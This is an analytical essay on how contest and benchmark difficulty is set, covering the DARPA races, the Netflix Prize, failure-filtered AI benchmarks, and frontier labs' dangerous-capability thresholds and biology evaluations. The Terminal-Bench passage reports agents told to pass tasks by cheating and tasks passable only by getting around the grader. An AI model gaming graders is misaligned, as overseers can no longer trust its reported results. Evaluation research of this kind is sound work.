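A simple model shows what these figures mean for a long race. If failures strike at random at a steady rate, the chance of finishing is

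P = exp(−L / m)

where L is the length of the course and m is the average distance between failures.

| Average distance between failures | Chance of finishing 132 miles | Chance of finishing 142 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| 140 miles | 39% | 36% |
| 418 miles | 73% | 71% |

The middle row is a cautious reading of Stanley's clean record, because a vehicle that fails every 140 miles on average still has about a 5% chance of driving 418 miles without a failure. On either reading, cutting ten miles from the course makes little difference, while a few months of debugging turned a vehicle with almost no chance into a serious contender. The percentages are rough, because real failures depend on the terrain and are less random than the calculation assumes.

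The model also explains why the first result was so misleading. Vehicles that fail every few miles will all stop near the start of a 142-mile course, and a spectator will conclude that success is decades away. By Shieber's second condition, DARPA's task looked far too hard in March 2004 but turned out to be about right.

The best vehicle of 2004, the Red Team's Hummer, Sandstorm, also returned in 2005 and finished second after a great deal of further work. DARPA reported that every vehicle in the second race was mechanically capable of finishing, and described the event as largely "a software race".

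The strongest evidence would come from running one year's vehicles on the other year's course. Princeton University's team came close to doing this. Its vehicle, Prospect Eleven, broke down between nine and ten miles into the 2005 race because its software never deleted old obstacles from memory. The students fixed this by changing one line of code in three places and went back to the desert. According to *2005 Grand Challenge*, a page by Princeton's student engineering group PAVE, the vehicle then drove most of the 2005 course and all of the 2004 course, including the mountain pass that had stopped the leaders.

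The students made these runs with no clock or judge, and they steered around some mud and ruts by hand. The journal article *Prospect Eleven* (2006) claims only "extensive portions" of both courses, which is less than the web page claims. Still, a vehicle that placed 19th in 2005 could apparently handle much of a route on which no vehicle had got past 7.4 miles the year before. Nobody seems to have tried unmodified 2004 vehicles on the 2005 course, but their failures in the first mile of the 2004 race suggest they would have done badly.

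Engineering therefore explains most of the improvement. The easier conditions probably affected how many vehicles finished, and perhaps how fast, but they can't explain how vehicles went from completing 5% of the course to completing all of it.

Finishing the course was weaker evidence of military driving ability than the headlines implied. Team Overbot (2005), an entrant, called the first race "an embarrassing debacle" and concluded that most of the course was on dirt roads, not trackless desert. Before the races, a DARPA program manager had found that off-road robots mistook tall weeds for solid barriers. The race didn't require teams to solve this problem, and Thrun and colleagues admit that Stanley couldn't tell tall grass from rocks either. They also admit that it couldn't drive in traffic.

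### Harder races after 2005

For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA moved its race from the desert to a closed air base in Victorville, California, where vehicles had to deal with moving traffic and obey the state's driving rules. DARPA could have expected more finishers if it had repeated the desert race, but it later wrote that it wanted "to further raise the bar" (DARPA, 2014).

The driving tasks in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge were much harder than those in its earlier desert races, but other conditions were easier. The course was about 60 miles long with a six-hour limit, so a vehicle needed to average only ten miles per hour. DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon won $2 million.

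DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights, which made the event safer. Had they been included, perhaps nobody would have finished. Leaving them out also let DARPA test how vehicles behave around other cars without first requiring them to solve every problem of city driving. It would therefore be unfair to attribute every simplification to a desire for publicity.

The Robotics Challenge, whose finals were in June 2015, is a clearer case of a sponsor making a task harder when it didn't have to. Its robots performed jobs that might be useful after a disaster, such as opening doors and turning valves. At the trials in December 2013, each robot had 30 minutes per task, and a safety line could catch it if it fell. The robots did well, and DARPA wrote a few months later that their performance had encouraged it to make the finals harder.

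In the finals, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks in a row without safety lines, while DARPA deliberately disrupted their radio links. Several fell over on camera. DARPA made some of the physical work easier, however, by replacing a ladder with a short flight of stairs and dropping a fire-hose task. Three robots completed all eight tasks, and a team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize.

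DARPA did not keep the safety lines, though a sponsor who cared only about a good show would have. It had seen in the trials that many robots could do the separate tasks, so it could raise the difficulty without much risk that every team would fail. It had no such evidence from the 2004 race.

### How Netflix's target compares

For the Netflix Prize, the pass criterion was a single number, and nobody could make the task easier by choosing a different road. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean square error:

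RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings)

If a program is off by half a star on one film and by one and a half stars on another, its error is √((0.25 + 2.25)/2), or about 1.12 stars. Netflix's own software had an error of 0.9525 on the test data, so a 10% improvement meant reducing it to 0.8572.

Netflix may have based the target on its own record. Its software was almost 10% better than predicting each film's average rating, and entrants had to improve on that software by roughly the same amount. Netflix doesn't seem to have based the number on what customers needed, since it never used the winning system.

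The leading team had improved on Netflix's software by 8.43% after one year and 9.44% after two, and took most of a third year to pass the 10% target. Netflix would have had a winner in the first year if the target had been 8%, and might never have had one if it had been 12%.

Netflix allowed at least five years for its contest and offered $50,000 progress prizes. To win one, an entrant had to beat the previous best by at least 1%, so these prizes could go unpaid, unlike Loebner's yearly award. They also gave Netflix something to announce before the contest ended. DARPA had no equivalent in 2004, so a team that drove seven miles won nothing.

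### Whether a sponsor needs a winner

The first Grand Challenge is good evidence that a sponsor can do without a winner, at least once. No team won the $1 million prize, so DARPA kept the money, and it announced another race the day after the first. It then got permission to double the prize, and applications rose from 106 to 195, of which 160 came from new teams. Scientific American included the first race in its awards for 2004 and called it "a resounding success".

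The failure made the later success more valuable, because four finishers so soon after a public humiliation showed rapid progress, and DARPA presented the result to Congress that way. If four vehicles had finished the first race, people might have thought that driverless vehicles had been easy all along.

By 2005, though, DARPA needed more than engineers' interest. One of its stated goals for the second race was to demonstrate a vehicle that could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances, which it hoped would change minds in the military. Tether said before that race that his job was to "take the technical excuse off the table". Another race without a finisher would have strengthened that excuse.

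A failed race in 2005 would also have caused practical problems. More than 1,000 people had worked on the 43 vehicles that reached that year's qualifying event, often in their own time, and some would surely have given up. DARPA's authority to award prizes was due to expire in 2007, leaving time for perhaps one or two more attempts before it had to ask Congress for an extension. Congress was already asking for more detail about the staff and money behind the prizes, and about plans to put the technology to use. Failure would also have made it hard to hold a display like the one DARPA put on in the Pentagon courtyard after the successful race, which showed the five vehicles that finished.

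DARPA therefore had a strong motive to make the second course easier. It also had a good technical reason, because when the best four vehicles stop within about two miles of one another, it is hard to tell which would cope best with a long journey. According to the report to Congress, however, DARPA surveyed several routes and picked the one most like the conditions American forces faced overseas. This doesn't explain the denser route file, which troops on an unfamiliar road would be unlikely to have.

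## Why recent benchmarks are built from tasks that models fail

DARPA waited 19 months for driverless vehicles that could finish its desert course, but a test for language models can become too easy within a year. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ten of the models that ARC Prize's *Results* lists between June and November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, can no longer use them to rank those models.

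Organizers respond with harder tests, and pressure to show progress can now encourage this too. A test that the best models fail gets attention on the day it comes out. A starting score of 3% also leaves room for years of visible gains, far more than a starting score of 70% would. The first company whose model does well can then announce a large improvement.

Recent benchmarks are built from tasks that models fail partly so that they can measure later models. A test on which every model scores 2% is a poor way to compare today's models, but it becomes useful once models improve. An organizer who wanted to compare both today's models and next year's would include questions suited to each. Publishing only the questions that today's models miss sacrifices the comparison between them and produces the lowest possible starting score.

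### How selection by failure works

An organizer can build such a test in five steps:

1. Ask experts for hard questions with answers.
2. Have several leading models try every question.
3. Throw out the questions that the models answer correctly.
4. Have people review the rest.
5. Publish the test with the models' scores, which are low largely because of step 3.

Removing the questions that one model answers correctly can make later models look better when they aren't. Suppose model A answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the organizer throws those out. Model B also answers 500 of the original questions correctly, 400 of them the same ones as A. On the 500 questions that remain, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. If B came out a few months after A, a chart of the results would show a large improvement. Running both models on all 1,000 questions would show a tie, but only an organizer who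 had kept the rejected questions could do that.

Removing the questions that models get right also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions, or 5%, have a wrong answer in the key, and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The organizer removes those 760 and keeps 190. The 50 faulty questions usually stay in too, because a correct answer is marked wrong and an incorrect answer seldom matches the one in the key. If all 50 stay, they make up 21% of the remaining 240 questions.

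In general, the share of faulty questions after the filter is

share = e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − p))

where e is the share before the filter and p is the proportion of sound questions that models answer correctly. With e at 5%, the share grows quickly as models improve.

| Sound questions that models answer correctly | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
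| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row. When models answer 80% of the sound questions, reviewers have to find 40 of the 50 faulty ones to bring the faulty share back down to 5%. If they find none, a flawless system will score only 79%, and people may mistake the missing 21% for a limit of the technology.

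### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, used this method to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would miss. About 13,000 questions went on to human review, and the final test has 2,500. The leading models of January 2025 all scored below 10%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

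If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers, that would be 3,500 faulty questions, or 27% of those that got past the models. This is a rough estimate, since writers could try several versions of the same question. The reviewers then had to find the faults, but they didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for a question chosen because the best models couldn't answer it.

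FutureHouse, a research group that applies AI to science, later audited the biology and chemistry questions and disputed some of the answers. In response, Phan and colleagues had experts recheck the answers, and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions across the whole test and about 18% in the disputed subjects. Some of the official answers they rejected may still be right, because experts also make mistakes on questions this hard.

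For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They found 668 correct as published, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. In one computer science question, the answer key had an acceptance rate slightly below 1 because different computing routines give slightly different numbers, but the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 1.

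The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

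Models gained about four times as much on the repaired questions as on the whole test. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scores, which is close to the share expected for a test that had few errors before it was filtered.

The repairs didn't change the order of these five models, so the faults did little harm to the ranking, but they made every model look weaker than it was. The faults would have benefited anyone who wanted a low starting score, and people who only wanted to rank models would have had little reason to notice them.

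The gains may be somewhat exaggerated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they judged the questions. Experts made the final decisions, but some repairs may still have moved the answer key toward the answers models tend to give. Alibaba also develops two of the eight models it tested.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 scored below 2%, and that OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in the company's demonstration. OpenAI had paid for the test, but the public learned this only when o3 appeared.

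Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch withholds. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them didn't know.

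In a reply quoted in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. The agreement was verbal, so outsiders had to trust both organizations' accounts of it.

OpenAI was therefore both sponsor and entrant, and it benefited from the test's difficulty. A score of 25% where earlier models got 2% makes a better announcement than 90% where they got 85%. This doesn't show that OpenAI asked for a hard test for that reason, or picked problems that its model could solve. Epoch says it wanted hard problems from the start and approached several possible funders. OpenAI later commissioned even harder problems, which would help it both measure and advertise its next models.

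### The human limit on ARC-AGI

Unlike the other two tests, ARC-AGI is limited to tasks that ordinary people can solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

Requiring two people to independently reach a puzzle's official answer prevents many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam. If they both reach it, the answer is probably right and the puzzle contains enough information to find it. A low score is then fairly good evidence that a model can't do something people can.

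The designers can't make a test too hard for everyone, because people must be able to solve the puzzles. When models catch up, the designers have to find something else that people still do better, and they have to do this more and more often. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025 scored 37.6%, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

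ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. The test measures both whether a model finishes and how efficiently it plays.

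ARC Prize reported in its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### What the setup does to the score

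The setup, or harness, is the software around a model that controls which tools the model has and what information carries over from one step to the next. ARC Prize uses the same standard setup for every company, and in it a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

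OpenAI objected to the standard setup in the summer of 2026, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran the model with its reasoning retained and said it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2%. ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach so that comparisons are fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and said it would report both results from then on.

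| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model's score on the standard setup depends heavily on how much reasoning it does. On the adapted setup, the model gets nearly everything right even at low effort, so that version of the test was already saturated.

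An entrant that stood to gain had asked for the easier conditions, which is usually a warning sign. But ARC Prize ran the same model under both conditions and published the results together, so anyone can see how much of the score came from the setup. This is harder to see in its list of results, which has a single column for ARC-AGI-3. That column shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, from the standard setup, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, from the easier one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

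The closest to a fair comparison over the life of the test is therefore between under 1% in March and 70.3% in November, which is still very fast progress. The adapted score is more useful for judging what a customer can do with the model. In one respect it's also the fairer comparison with people, because they remembered their earlier thinking when they played.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test self-improving AI and "open-ended innovation". Few members of the public could do well on such tests, so the designers may have to give up the rule that has kept their tasks fair.

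### Real and artificial difficulty in Terminal-Bench

Without that rule, it's hard to know whether a task that every model fails is difficult or broken. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Terminal-Bench, which gives AI agents practical jobs that they do by typing commands into a computer.

Reviewers for one terminal-agent benchmark keep asking for harder tasks. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for the project, writes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) that many tasks for the second version would now be too easy. The rules for the third version exclude anything an average undergraduate could do in a few days. Bercovich also describes a growing market for benchmark tasks and pressure to produce them quickly.

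Some authors meet the demand for difficult tasks by removing words from working instructions until models fail. *Good Benchmarks* calls these tasks "trivial once well specified". Others require such a complicated output format that an agent fails for writing a dollar sign where the grader accepts only a plain number. An author can also limit the computer's memory or speed without telling the agent.

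In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such problems are, using the project's records of 639 tasks and 28,801 agent runs, which cost $105,933 in total. Bercovich is one of the seven authors, so this was partly an audit by insiders, though an unflattering one.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues concentrated on the 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly. The records included three kinds of control run. One ran the task author's solution, which should pass, and another submitted nothing, which should fail. In the third, an agent was told to pass by any means, including cheating. The researchers then checked each task for faults in a fixed order, stopping at the first one they found.

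| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| At least half of the failures came from the computing infrastructure | 8 |
| An agent could pass only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| The author's solution passed and no fault turned up | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks, about one in five, had a fault that could explain why no agent passed. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work. On another, agents failed 33 times although the author's solution worked, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The results list both tasks at 0%.

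Some of the 78 tasks without a known fault may not be hard. For 53 of them, the author's solution had run only once, and a grader that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say their label doesn't prove a task is intrinsically hard.

The analysis also covered 555 proposed tasks that never made it into the benchmark. Reviewers most often rejected a task because it was too easy. Agents passed the tasks rejected as too easy 64% of the time on average, compared with 17% for tasks with ambiguous instructions and 18% for tasks that were broken or behaved unpredictably. An organizer who selected tasks only by how often agents failed would have preferred the ambiguous and broken ones. A language model classified the reasons for rejection from the reviewers' discussions, so the categories are approximate.

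One way to expose artificial difficulty is to add the missing detail and run the task again. *Good Benchmarks* argues that if the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew one fact. The essay also advises suspicion when several agents give the same wrong answer. They may all have made the same mistake, or they may have found a reasonable reading of the instructions that the author overlooked.

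Organizers might also be able to choose hard tasks without first seeing which ones models fail. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 software repair tasks. They measured features such as the size of the code base and how many separate places a correct repair has to change. They then trained a program to predict from these features whether an agent would succeed. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it didn't, the program correctly picked out the solved one about 86% of the time.

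Choosing tasks by such features would not favor tasks with wrong answer keys the way choosing tasks that models fail does. The method still needs testing on other models, because all the attempts came from Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent never solved 32.5% of the tasks, and some of those may have been broken too, so the program may have learned partly to recognize broken tasks.

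## How AI companies define and test for dangerous capabilities

Companies hope for high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities can oblige a company to restrict its own product. The company also has more control over these tests than most entrants have over a shared challenge. It chooses which dangers to test for, picks most of the tests, runs them on its own model and decides what the results mean.

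A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The capability thresholds in such a framework resemble the pass criterion of a competition, except that the developer strengthens safeguards when a model passes.

### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

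OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for each kind of risk. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table lists those from its September 2025 framework.

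| | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: helps people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | No threshold in the policy | Could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: lets experts develop highly dangerous new ones | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself | High: as useful to each researcher as a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research |
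| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

Anthropic tests for hacking ability even though its policy sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with that model in September, covers the cyber tests and the safeguards that limit what users can do.

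Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", which careful people could apply differently. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version's High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague". It also points out that a model could make human hackers much more effective before it automates anything.

Anthropic's AI research threshold is more exact. It requires the rate of progress to double, so that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

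### One biology threshold, step by step

Anthropic goes through about eight steps to decide whether a model has reached CB-2, and most of them leave it a lot of discretion.

| Step | Who decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Anthropic | Nearly everything, including who the attackers are and what they can afford |
| Threshold in words | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the wording |
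| Proxy tests | Anthropic's staff, with outside partners | The policy doesn't prescribe any tests |
| Cut-off score | Nobody, in the case of biology | Whether any given score is high enough |
| Elicitation | Anthropic's staff | Which version of the model to test, with which tools and for how long |
| Expert judgment | Experts taking part in Anthropic's tests | How to rate the model, and how much weight the ratings get |
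| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | How to combine results that disagree |
| Safeguards | The same two people | The details, above a minimum level |

In the harm scenario, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities wants to make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

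A model crosses the threshold if it would let the team do without that specialist. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large enough difference.

Asking volunteers to develop a weapon would be irresponsible, so Anthropic uses proxy tests, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest public account of these tests. In one, the model works out how unfamiliar RNA sequences behave and designs new ones. Anthropic compares the model's results with those of 57 people who combine biology with machine learning. In another, the model predicts how changes to a virus's outer shell will affect the virus.

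In a third test, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, and two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

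This is some evidence that a model can replace expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, though the specialists still noticed technical details the model missed. Five teams are too few to be conclusive, and ordinary specialists are not among the few hundred people in the harm scenario.

Anthropic's policy gives no cut-off score for any of these tests. The company writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For AI research, however, Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that a model able to replace its research staff would probably score 85% on a test made from real engineering problems, and that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The 85% figure is still a judgment, but readers can check whether a model scores above or below it.

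The nearest equivalent in biology is a scale on which experts rate how much a model helped them try to plan an attack. A 0 means the model was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 means it gave rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating from the biology experts was 2. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, replacing one of them could change the results as much as a new model does. No expert has given a model a 4, but Anthropic has not promised to treat a 4 as proof that a model has reached CB-2.

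Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can also decide the result. Most participants had web search, research tools and an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could have. A poor setup could hide as much ability in a biology test as the standard setup did on ARC-AGI-3, and a company has less reason to complain about a low score when the test measures danger.

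Anthropic (2026) found in a 2024 review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 praised its planning and its knowledge of published research. They also found that it rarely had new ideas, gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to question its advice caught more of the errors. This is a good argument against concluding that the model meets CB-2, since a team without a specialist is less likely to notice mistakes. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, found that Anthropic's decision rested mostly on weaknesses like these.

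Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions about its risk assessments and how those assessments affect a release. The board has to approve only if the argument depends heavily on the danger other companies' models already pose.

A model that reaches CB-1 needs at least Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but that Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to doing so.

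The safeguards don't always follow from the thresholds. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but still gave it broader biology safeguards, which limit access to research that could do harm as well as good. Opus 5.5 has them too. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5 has only the narrower safeguards, although Anthropic places it in the same category, at CB-1 and below CB-2. In practice, then, there is a third threshold between CB-1 and CB-2 that the policy doesn't define.

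Anthropic can also adjust a safeguard without reconsidering the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work with potentially harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Showing danger and failing to rule it out

A company can choose to add safeguards only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or to add them unless tests show that it isn't. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong. When the evidence is weak, the company can release the model without extra safeguards under the first rule but not under the second.

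*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports an uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory, 77 with help from AI models and 76 with only the internet. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in producing a virus from its genetic code. Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

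The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. A standard approximation gives the range of ratios that fit the data:

range = 0.79 × exp(± 1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76))

This range is about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial's results are consistent with models either badly hindering novices or more than doubling their chance of success.

| Rule | What the trial shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
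| Add safeguards if the trial shows that models help | No significant help | No extra safeguards |
| Add safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling of success | A doubling remains possible | Extra safeguards |

The two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same nine successes. Running a smaller trial would also make a company more likely to avoid extra safeguards under the first rule, because small trials rarely find significant differences, but would make avoiding them harder under the second.

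The trial's other results suggest that AI may have helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. When the researchers combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

The trial can't show how much later models help, because the participants worked in the summer of 2025, more than a year before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. It also provides little evidence about CB-2, because a novice who has trouble growing cells is very different from a well-funded team of PhDs. But it is still good evidence that written tests can overstate how much a model helps someone in the lab, since the models of 2025 already did well on many biology tests.

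Companies have often applied the second rule. According to a summary of the May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the new product as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

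OpenAI did something similar for cyberattacks in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes early tests of Astra, a model still in development. After a few days of results, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model during training. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra could break into many well-defended systems by itself, that work could have continued.

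Ruling out danger is expensive and sometimes impossible. No trial can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, so a company has to decide how much help is too much. If it sets the limit very low, it will treat every capable model as dangerous and block many legitimate biologists. This kind of problem led Anthropic to loosen its filters.

Mowshowitz's disagreement with Anthropic over AI research also involves the burden of proof. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The threshold is 2, so the conclusion depends on whether the danger has to be proven or ruled out. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

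METR's estimate doesn't settle the question, because it may not measure the same thing as the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires progress as a whole to speed up, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI doubled the speed of research while something else halved it. METR (2026) also noted that its evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

### The decisions on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

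In September 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it had no proof. It had written in the Mythos 5.1 card that it's hard to be fully confident whether any model passes that threshold. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models it had "conservatively" treated the same way. The safeguards already existed, so if Anthropic overestimated the danger, it had only kept some unnecessary filters.

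Anthropic also used a comparison to assess CB-2, but reached the opposite conclusion. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold, and shared its weaknesses. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that people without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

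Comparing each new model with an earlier one is reliable only if the judgment about the first model was sound. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the company's decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can do that and remain below CB-2 as long as it doesn't replace a specialist. Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 was similar to Mythos 5.1. Several modest gains could add up to a large one without any single comparison showing it.

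Mythos 5.2, released in November, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The evidence Mowshowitz quotes from the system card includes another set of 16-hour planning exercises. One was on viruses that infect bacteria, and another was on rare-earth metals.

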